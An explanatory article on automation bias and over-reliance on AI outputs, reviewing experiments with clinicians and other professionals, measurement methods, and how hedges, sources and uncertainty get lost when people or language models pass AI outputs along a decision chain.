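# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI outputs in multi-step human decision chains

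## What is automation bias, and what is a decision chain?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available information, including correct information that contradicts it. The output may be an alarm, a score, a recommended action or a paragraph generated by an AI language model. Psychologists first studied the bias in pilots, and later work has covered hospitals, industrial control rooms and the military.

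A decision chain is the sequence of people, and sometimes further AI systems, that an AI output passes through before someone acts on it. In many workplaces, one person sees the output first and another acts on it. For example, a colleague might summarise the output, someone else might copy the summary into a file, and the file might then go to a manager or a senior doctor.

### The basic terms

A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist named it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who overlooks a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows it. Such omissions often result from complacency, in which people stop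 watching a system closely because they assume it is working.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or delegating to an AI a decision that people should have kept. Over-reliance is a behavior, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone with little trust in a system may still accept its answer to save time. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring an AI output that is right. Psychologists have documented this as algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often avoid it afterwards, even where it outperforms them.

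Researchers use the term "automation bias" loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely, which doesn't separate the inclination from the act. A person can accept a wrong output without bias, simply because there was nothing else to go on. Jovchevski and colleagues build this into the concept by applying the term only where the person had access to evidence that conflicted with the output. On their definition, a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction is biased if the instruments contradict it, but not if no contrary reading is in sight. They would also excuse a person whose workload made checking an unreasonable demand.

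Agreeing with an AI is not necessarily an error, since most outputs of a good system are right and the person may have reached the same answer alone. Even accepting a wrong output can be reasonable if checking every case would be a greater burden than the occasional mistake. To call a pattern of agreement over-reliance, we need to know how often people accept wrong outputs and what they gain from accepting right ones.

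### From control rooms to clinics

Concern about how well people monitor automation predates the term "automation bias". *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge thought the watching was close to hopeless. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because they can copy readings without taking them in.

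Bainbridge's deeper objection was that the operator is given "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than the operator and take more factors into account, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see on what basis the operator should overrule the computer.

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, while a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. By 1996, Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka were using the term "automation bias". Two years later, Mosier's group described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental short cut,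 "for vigilant information seeking and processing".

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an early laboratory experiment that showed both the benefits and the drawbacks of an automated aid. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six more.

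The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events. Students with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one of them followed none. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the other 88 events. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a missed event costs, and an average score hides the question. (These were students with a demanding joystick task, so the rates themselves do not carry over to working pilots.)

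Researchers at first treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both and proposed a single model that explains them mainly through attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, then systematically reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare, retrieving 13,821 papers and keeping 74. They wrote that most research showed decision support improved performance overall, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. They found that the strength of the bias varied with trust, confidence and experience of the task, and with workload, complexity and time pressure.

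### Why people defer

Automation lets people direct their limited attention to other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. But divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found the bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting an ECG, the trace of a heart's electrical activity.

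Checking also takes effort, and when the system is usually right, most checks find no error. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. To verify most diagnoses, participants had to click open two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. In earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. These people had generally not checked the aid's diagnoses properly. Only a minority of the participants who had opened every necessary reading accepted the wrong diagnosis.

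Manzey and colleagues concluded from their second experiment that a person can go wrong by not opening the contradictory readings, by seeing but discounting them, or by having them on the screen without taking them in. They call the last of these a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Anyone who audits clicks or page views to find out whether staff are checking an AI will miss this effect.

People trust a system more when it has a good record. In experiments by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them, and Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of successes. But people can defer to a system without overrating it. Students who used an automated aid in Skitka's study thought it was right about 81% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the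 time, and they still followed most of its wrong directives.

The remaining explanation is that people may defer to computers because they believe computers have better judgment than they do. Researchers disagree about how much this belief explains. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between it and commission errors. Their earlier work had found a strong link, but in a task where all the relevant data was easy to see. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's team interpreted this difference to mean that attention and effort matter far more than belief once information becomes hard to obtain.

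Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the output without consulting contrary evidence within reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the output anyway. They liken weak bias to negligence and treat strong bias as deference. Putting the contrary evidence on the same screen should therefore help a person who never looked for it, but will do little for one who has already seen it and still followed the output.

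The form of the output may matter too. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots in simulated icing in 2001 and found that a wrong output did more harm when the aid also recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing. Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students with three levels of automation and found complacency and bias at every level, but no similar increase at higher levels. Language models also produce fluent, assured prose. This could plausibly make automation bias more likely, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, but none of the studies in the review tested the idea directly.

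### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments borrow a design from research on human advice. A machine, the advisor, gives advice to a person, the judge, who alone makes the final decision.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's output. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the rate doesn't separate people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. If a doctor and a model are each right on 90% of the same yes-or-no questions, they will agree on at least 80% of them, even if the doctor never sees the model's answers.

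Researchers often ask people for one answer before they see the AI's advice and another after. The switching rate is the share of cases in which a person replaces their first answer with the AI's. Some switches improve the answer. A switch from a correct first answer to wrong AI advice is called a negative consultation.

In a doctoral thesis, Kate Goddard studied how often computer advice improved or worsened doctors' prescribing decisions. Twenty-six NHS general practitioners each prescribed for 20 simulated patients, 520 cases in all, first alone and then with computer advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice led them to switch from a wrong prescription to a correct one in 13.1% of cases and from a correct one to a wrong one in 5.2%, raising accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%.

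The 5.2% looks small partly because it is a share of all 520 cases, which makes it 27 reversals. The advice was wrong in only 156 cases. If the doctors' first answers were right in about half of those, as they were overall, wrong advice overturned roughly a third of the correct answers it could have overturned. Published rates of automation bias differ a good deal because of choices like this, so it helps to check the denominators before comparing them.

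In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of expert readers of X-rays, participants indicated in only two instances (1.1%) that the AI's feedback would change their mind. A switching rate this low could reflect good judgement or a failure to take useful advice, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

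weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 10%, sees a model's estimate of 30% and settles on 25%. The weight given to the advice is (25 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.75, so the doctor moved three quarters of the way to the model's figure. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the divisor is zero. The weight measures only how far the doctor moved, and whether 0.75 is too much or too little depends on how good the model is compared with the doctor.

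All the before-and-after measures need a recorded first judgement. Everyday work seldom produces one, except under commit-first review, in which the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's. Reliance on language models is even harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a user interacts with the model over many turns, so there is no single moment of acceptance. The user may also accept the general direction of an answer while doubting a particular claim in it. They propose measuring how far the user's final text differs from earlier drafts, and planting errors in the model's output to see whether people rely on it less when it is wrong.

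### An X-ray on its way to a prescription

Each of these measures covers only one person and one output. A decision chain involves multiple people and outputs, and a fictional hospital case illustrates the difference this makes.

Software analyses a chest X-ray, gives it a score of 0.30 for pneumonia and adds the words "cannot exclude". A junior doctor near the end of a shift writes "AI flags pneumonia" in the record. A colleague shortens this to "pneumonia" in the handover note. The next morning the consultant, the senior doctor in charge, reads the note and prescribes antibiotics.

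If the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies, then about 30 of every 100 patients with this score have pneumonia and about 70 do not. (If it is not calibrated, 0.30 means only that the X-ray looks more suspicious to the software than one with a score of 0.20.)

The junior doctor's line is a summary. It leaves out the number and the hedge, which is any wording that marks uncertainty or a limit, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". The handover note is a reinterpretation, because it turns a statement about a machine's output into a statement about the patient. It also drops the claim's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, including whether an AI produced it. The case reaches the consultant through escalation, which means passing it to someone with more authority or stronger powers to act. A hand-off is any point at which one member of the chain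 passes a message, score or file to the next, and it can involve more than one of these operations. For example, the junior doctor's summary is also a slight reinterpretation, because changing "cannot exclude" to "flags" suggests that the software found something.

If the patient does not have pneumonia, the consultant has acted on a misreading of an AI output without knowing that an AI was involved. By the standard of Jovchevski and colleagues, that is not automation bias unless the consultant also passed over contrary evidence, such as a normal temperature and normal blood tests. The junior doctor may not have been biased either, and may have believed exactly what the software reported. The patient can therefore be treated as if pneumonia were certain without anyone in the chain mistaking 30% for a certainty.

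Checking gets harder further along the chain. The junior doctor could have opened the image and the score in a minute, but the consultant would first have to suspect that a score existed. If effort affects checking more than belief does when evidence is hard to reach, as Skitka's group concluded, the person with the most power to act is also the least likely to check.

The prescription may still be right. About 30 of those 100 patients do have pneumonia, and a 30% chance may be enough to justify treating a frail patient. But the consultant never gets to make that judgment, because "pneumonia" on a handover note looks the same whether the chance was 30% or 95%.

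The same score could lead to an omission error if the hospital had set the software to report only findings above 0.50. The junior doctor would write "AI: nothing flagged", the handover note would become "chest clear", and the consultant would look elsewhere for the cause of the fever, including in the 30 patients out of 100 who have pneumonia.

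## How often do people follow an AI output that is wrong?

In experiments with one person and one AI, people followed wrong outputs anywhere from about one time in fifty to well over half the time. The rates vary because researchers counted differently, tested different people and set different tasks. Radiologists reading knee scans almost never abandoned a correct judgement because an AI contradicted it. Members of the public who could ask an AI about obscure film details got almost nine answers in ten wrong.

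### Experts who judge first

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each participant judged the same 20 images twice, first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's errors were those of a working model, not planted by the researchers. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the others.

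An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. Sequencing a sample with a smaller share can give a false negative. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided readings (about 7%), called negative consultations, an expert who had been right without the AI joined it on the wrong side of 25%. In 29 readings, the AI's advice corrected an expert's wrong answer.

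The 7% is a share of all cases, as in Goddard's prescribing study, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists are not very consistent when they estimate tumour cells by eye, and one who says 23% one week might say 27% a fortnight later with no help. The experiment had no second unaided round to show how often this happens.

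The experts' mean error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The average could improve even though harmful crossings outnumbered helpful ones, because an estimate can move several points closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the samples they describe add up to 314 people. Of those 314, 274 assessed endoscopy videos, so the pooled results are mostly about endoscopy.

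The measure of automation bias covers cases in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It divides how often clinicians switched to the AI's answer by how often they kept their own. The pooled ratio was 0.19, so clinicians switched about one time in six. When the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the ratio of keeping the wrong answer to switching was 2.00, so clinicians rejected the correction about two times in three. Clinicians in these studies were therefore more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, though the AI still prevented about one error for every 11 decisions.

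Results from individual studies differ considerably from the pooled figures. Twelve radiologists who examined knee MRI scans were right 79% of the time on their own and gave in to wrong AI advice only about 2% of the time. Twenty-one medical professionals who read ECGs were right 56% of the time on their own and gave in to wrong advice about a quarter of the time. The radiologists also rejected the great majority of the AI's correct advice, so they are not a good model for how to use it.

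### Doctors who received planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

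Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and the group given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group listed the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 23 points on each case that had one. The drop was presumably larger for participants who read the bad advice, since some never opened it. The trial did not record what the physicians thought beforehand, so we cannot tell which of them abandoned a correct diagnosis and which never had one.

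Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in an experiment on mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast image is, and saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

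This comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so we cannot tell from it how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been hard to read. But the result has some support from other research. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

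In each of these experiments, the system's error rate stayed roughly constant during the test, but real systems can deteriorate during use. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this situation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

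In the final block the AI was wrong every time, so the physicians could have agreed with it in at most 42% of cases. Yet just six of the 48 physicians mentioned the decline without being prompted, and a direct question from the researchers raised that number only to 18. Overruling individual answers evidently did not lead most of them to conclude that the system was broken. This may matter more than the drop in accuracy to a hospital that relies on its doctors to report a faulty system.

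One group of physicians in the trial used commit-first review, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. They scored 52% in the final block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, and Neely notes that the researchers call their findings initial evidence, so I would not read this as proof that committing first does harm. But the result gives no sign that it protected physicians when the AI was failing.

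### People who could have said "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer, but most experiments do not offer that choice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the small language model they used got nearly all the answers wrong. Stronger models answered many of the questions correctly, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

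In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could choose to ask the AI. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

Across the experiments, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, their average rating rose with AI from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

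Three of the experiments added a small incentive for some participants, who gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With the incentive, people asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. The incentive had much less effect on their willingness to decline. When the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question, the share of declined answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it.

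In the last experiment, paid participants with AI got 14% of questions right, declined to answer 7% and got the other 79% wrong, losing an average of about 6.5 cents a question. Paid participants without AI lost less than one cent a question. These sums are tiny, and a larger penalty or a threat to someone's reputation might have had more effect. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that they tested only an AI that was almost always wrong, so nobody knows whether advice that is usually right would make people decline less often to the same extent.

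### Why the rates differ

A pathologist can look at the tissue to judge whether the AI's estimate is plausible, but someone who has never watched *Momo* would have to leave the questionnaire and search to check the turtle's colour. Many of the wrong film answers would not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because the participants had no contrary evidence in front of them. The physicians in Pakistan were somewhere in between, since they could use other medical resources but had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case.

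People do not always act on an error, even when it is visible. In the final block of the heart-sounds trial, the researchers deliberately showed physicians information on the screen that did not match what they heard. According to Neely, the physicians still did not reliably override the AI.

Experience reduces reliance in most of these studies. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance fell with each increase in years of practice. The most experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions best, although they still got more than half of those cases wrong. But experienced people may be harder to persuade whether or not the advice is good. In the hiring experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recommendations that were always correct raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 16.8 percentage points and that of more experienced ones by only 10.9.

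The evidence on workload is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of their images. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 readings each. With the countdown, the experts did move further towards the AI's estimates, covering 54% of the distance on average instead of 48%. When they were misled, their estimates were also further from the truth, off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 such readings in each condition, with a very wide spread, so that difference could easily be chance. Some earlier studies found more reliance under time pressure, and others found less. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

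Dell'Acqua mainly wanted to know whether people put less effort into checking a more reliable AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, some had perfect recommendations, and the others had an AI that was right about 85% or 75% of the time. Recruiters with an AI learned from the instructions how good it was, and they practised with it before the main task.

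Recruiters agreed with the better of the two imperfect AIs 74% of the time and with the weaker one 53%. Those with the weaker AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the better one spent about 19, slightly less than recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua concluded that a good AI can make people "fall asleep at the wheel", and that a worse one may sometimes lead to better decisions.

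The evidence for less effort is stronger than the evidence for worse decisions. Recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time with no AI, 74.4% with the better AI and 75.4% with the weaker one, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI did more clearly better only on a second measure, which gave extra credit for being confident and right, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

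Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording could have caused the effect. He also notes that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it. In his view, they were too alert, and their interventions lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. They could still have relied on the AI too much in some cases, accepting some wrong recommendations while overruling a larger number of right ones.

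### Tired participants and neglected advice

Laboratory studies may exaggerate over-reliance by making people repeat the same task for too long. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) noted in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that participants often make 20 to 50 near-identical decisions in a row, which few jobs require. They asked 47 people to guess occupations from 50 short biographies with an AI's help. The AI made one mistake in every block of five biographies. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the share who accepted the mistake rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, according to the researchers' fitted trend. These participants also spent less and less time on each biography.

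If fatigue were the cause, shorter sessions should have reduced over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues had other participants do five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions, and over-reliance was no lower overall. These participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. People might also come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, however the work is arranged, and that would also happen in real workplaces. For now, the criticism is a reason to be wary of exact percentages from long experiments, but it does not explain the results from the physicians in Pakistan, who had only six cases.

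AI outputs in experiments are also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate in a system they use every day. This could instead lower the rate at which participants follow wrong outputs, since people tend to check a system more once they have seen it fail.

Under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those with conventional resources 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the final diagnoses.

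How much weight advice deserves depends partly on whether it adds new information. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should move about halfway towards good advice if it is independent of their own estimate, but that they move only about 30% of the way towards advice from other people. The pathologists moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, but this was not necessarily the right amount, because they and the AI were looking at the same image and their estimates were therefore not independent.

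Suppose a doctor starts at even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and an X-ray raises the doctor's estimate to 60%. An AI that has seen only the same X-ray also reports 60%. If the doctor treats these as two separate pieces of evidence, the odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. But if the AI picked up on exactly the same features as the doctor, the probability is still 60%. A doctor can make this mistake without accepting a wrong output, because the AI's 60% may be accurate. Double counting also makes agreement between a person and an AI look more reassuring than it is.

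### From one person to a chain

All of these participants saw the AI's output directly and knew, or believed, that it came from a machine. Most could also examine the image or the case file. The consultant in the pneumonia example had only the word "pneumonia" in a handover note. How people respond to a wrong score on a screen is weak evidence of how they will respond to a colleague's note that leaves out the score.

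The rates at which individuals miss AI errors cannot simply be multiplied along a chain. If two people each miss half of an AI's errors, a quarter of the errors will get past both when their misses are unrelated, and half will when they miss the same ones. An experiment that tests people one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, nor can it show how the second person is affected by knowing that the first has already checked.

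Confidence is a particular problem at a hand-off because a colleague further along the chain would normally take a confident report as a sign that the sender has good grounds for it. With an AI involved, the sender may be confident only because the AI gave an answer. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI's help, and they relied on the AI more in the readings where they felt surer. The film participants became far more confident while getting far more answers wrong.

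## What is lost when an AI summarises or rewrites an output?

Sometimes another AI passes on the information at a hand-off. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes care services in the UK and the US that already use language models to condense long case notes. If a summarising tool had written the handover note in the hospital example, the score and the hedge would have disappeared without anyone deciding to drop them. Even when every sentence in such a summary is true, the reader cannot see what is missing.

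### One news story, retold 100 times

The most detailed evidence comes from a machine version of the telephone game, in which each player repeats a message to the next. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the earlier step, then received that message and the same instruction. They ran this 100-step chain 100 times.

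Of the 26 items tracked from the story, an average of 8.8 were left after 100 steps, and almost all of the loss happened in the first 20. The story shrank to about 50 words. A final instruction to rewrite the message for a human reader brought back almost nothing.

Some kinds of information lasted far longer than others:

| Kind of information | Items tracked | Steps until half had gone |
|---|---|---|
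| Place, organisation, sum of money, quantities | 6 | More than 100 |
| People's names, dates, the vote count | 8 | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, the project's duration | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | 5 | 1 |

The claims were opinions and arguments from people in the story. In the original, for example, Councilman Robert Tran votes against the library plan. He says the timeline is unrealistic and the budget will probably increase, and he mentions a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. One version that came out of the chain leaves out Tran. According to that version, the library project "faces significant risks, including a high probability of schedule delays", and could go over budget by up to 40%.

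This version presents one opponent's argument as a fact about the project and turns a figure about a park into a forecast about libraries. A reader who wanted to check the 40% would not know that it came from Tran or that it described something else. Counting which figures survive would miss these changes, because the 40% is still there. This version also dates the start of the project to January 2024, a year that appears nowhere in the original.

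### Why the first few steps matter most

Few workplaces would pass a message through 100 machines, so the early steps are more relevant than the final count. The simplest model of loss assumes that every item has the same chance, r, of surviving each step:

share left after n steps = rⁿ

Going from 26 items to 8.8 in 100 steps requires an r of about 0.989, a loss of roughly 1% per step. That would leave about 21 items at step 20, but the real chains had only about nine by then. Fitting the model to step 20 instead gives an r of about 0.948, which would leave almost no items at step 100.

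A model with a plateau fits much better. It assumes that a share of the items, p, never disappears:

share left after n steps = p + (1 − p)rⁿ

Here p is about one third. The table suggests why the average falls quickly and then flattens. Hedges and claims had a half-life of one step, while the city's name survived in every run, so the loss slows once the fragile items are gone. A 50-word message also has little left to cut.

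The expected loss over a short chain depends heavily on which model of loss we use. At a constant 1% per step, three summaries would lose less than one of the 26 items. But the half-lives in the table imply that three summaries would remove at least six of the 12 most fragile items, which a reader would need to judge how far to believe the rest. A hospital that reasoned from the 100-step total could easily conclude that a single summary was harmless.

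*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a similar problem in a much shorter chain. It evaluated a system in which one AI agent interviews an author, another extracts the content and a third answers the recipient's questions. Both hand-offs lost or distorted information. The system also presented explicit facts, reasonable inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked small language models to rephrase 30 news articles 100 times while preserving the full meaning. Factual accuracy fell more steadily than in the library story and showed no clear sign of levelling off. In their main experiments, models repeatedly translated texts out of English and back. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai,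 the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation and that there had been an explosion.

The difference may arise because a model can drop a detail when summarising but has to put something in its place when translating or rephrasing. The models in this study had only seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the speed of the decline probably does not apply to the systems organisations use now.

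### Certain and doubtful claims start to sound alike

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight. They called the link "speculative" in the most cautious version and weight loss "a biological certainty" in the most extreme. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 (highly hedged) to 10 (absolute certainty). After 100 steps, they had all converged on about 4.4, with only 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest.

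So machine retelling doesn't simply inflate confidence. The cautious texts became more confident, by up to 1.8 points, and the confident ones became less so, by up to 2.6. The problem for a decision chain is that the reader can no longer tell them apart. Suppose one X-ray report has the words "cannot exclude pneumonia" and another has "findings diagnostic of pneumonia". If both reach the consultant as moderately confident statements, the wording is of no help in deciding which patient to treat first. (The first score after the start came at step 10, so it is unclear how much of this convergence would happen in two or three steps.)

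A model can delete an author's hedge while adding one of its own, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the rapid loss of hedges from the library story, which had only two tracked hedges. The version without Tran still has "potential" in front of "budget overruns". An author usually hedges for a reason, such as a small sample or a blurred image, but a hedge that a model adds while rewriting may have no such basis, because the model has only the previous message to go on.

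Sources can change in the same way. One of the cautious sweetener texts refers to "some scattered observations". After 100 steps, a version of it began with "Recent research suggests" and said that people make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. The original mentions no research and suggests only that preferences might "shift elsewhere".

The loss of uncertainty also affects any AI further along the chain. *LProp* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work through tasks in successive steps, warns that when a hand-off keeps a result but omits its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise. Passing on a score only partly helps, because it does not show what the alternatives were. A score of 0.30 for pneumonia, for example, does not show whether the other possibilities are a healthy lung or a tumour. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*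 (2026) describes the same problem for whoever checks the final answer, who receives polished prose with no trace of the weak evidence or unstable choices that should have prompted a closer look.

Disagreement also tends to disappear. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a text that gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data, and after 100 steps fewer than one of the three remained on average. The original also stated that every approach involves trade-offs, and 59% of the final versions still acknowledged this. In a separate test, they put four arguments about a policy into one text. The two stronger arguments kept more of their content than the two weaker ones, but the gap was small or absent when each argument was relayed alone. A valid but less striking objection is therefore more likely to be lost when it shares a document with stronger points, as it would in most case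 files.

Emotional tone changed most at the last step. The researchers relayed a post from someone terrified about moving to a new job. After 100 steps between machines, another language model still classified 96% of the versions as anxious. A single instruction to share the message with a human reader reduced that to 27%, and most of the others became hopeful. Any summary for a person includes a step like this. No one tested whether the same would happen to a nurse's worried note about a patient, where a shift towards optimism would be harmful.

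### Readers learn less and may trust more

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people online for each experiment in a series. Some read an original text, and others read a version that had been through the whole chain. On four factual questions about the library story, readers of the original got 81% right and readers of the relayed version got 42% right.

The gap is due to missing information, not poorer memory. The relayed version did not mention the number of new jobs or Councilman Tran, which were the answers to two of the questions, and only 2% and 1% of readers got those questions right. The same readers scored 78% and 88% on the other two questions, so they took in most of what they read.

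The question about Tran asked who had called the timeline unrealistic, and the only other choices were the mayor and the library director. Readers of the relayed version had seen only the mayor's name, so many of them presumably attributed the objection to her, although she had said that she would sign the measure. Omitting the source of a claim can lead readers to attribute it to the wrong person, as well as leave them not knowing who made it.

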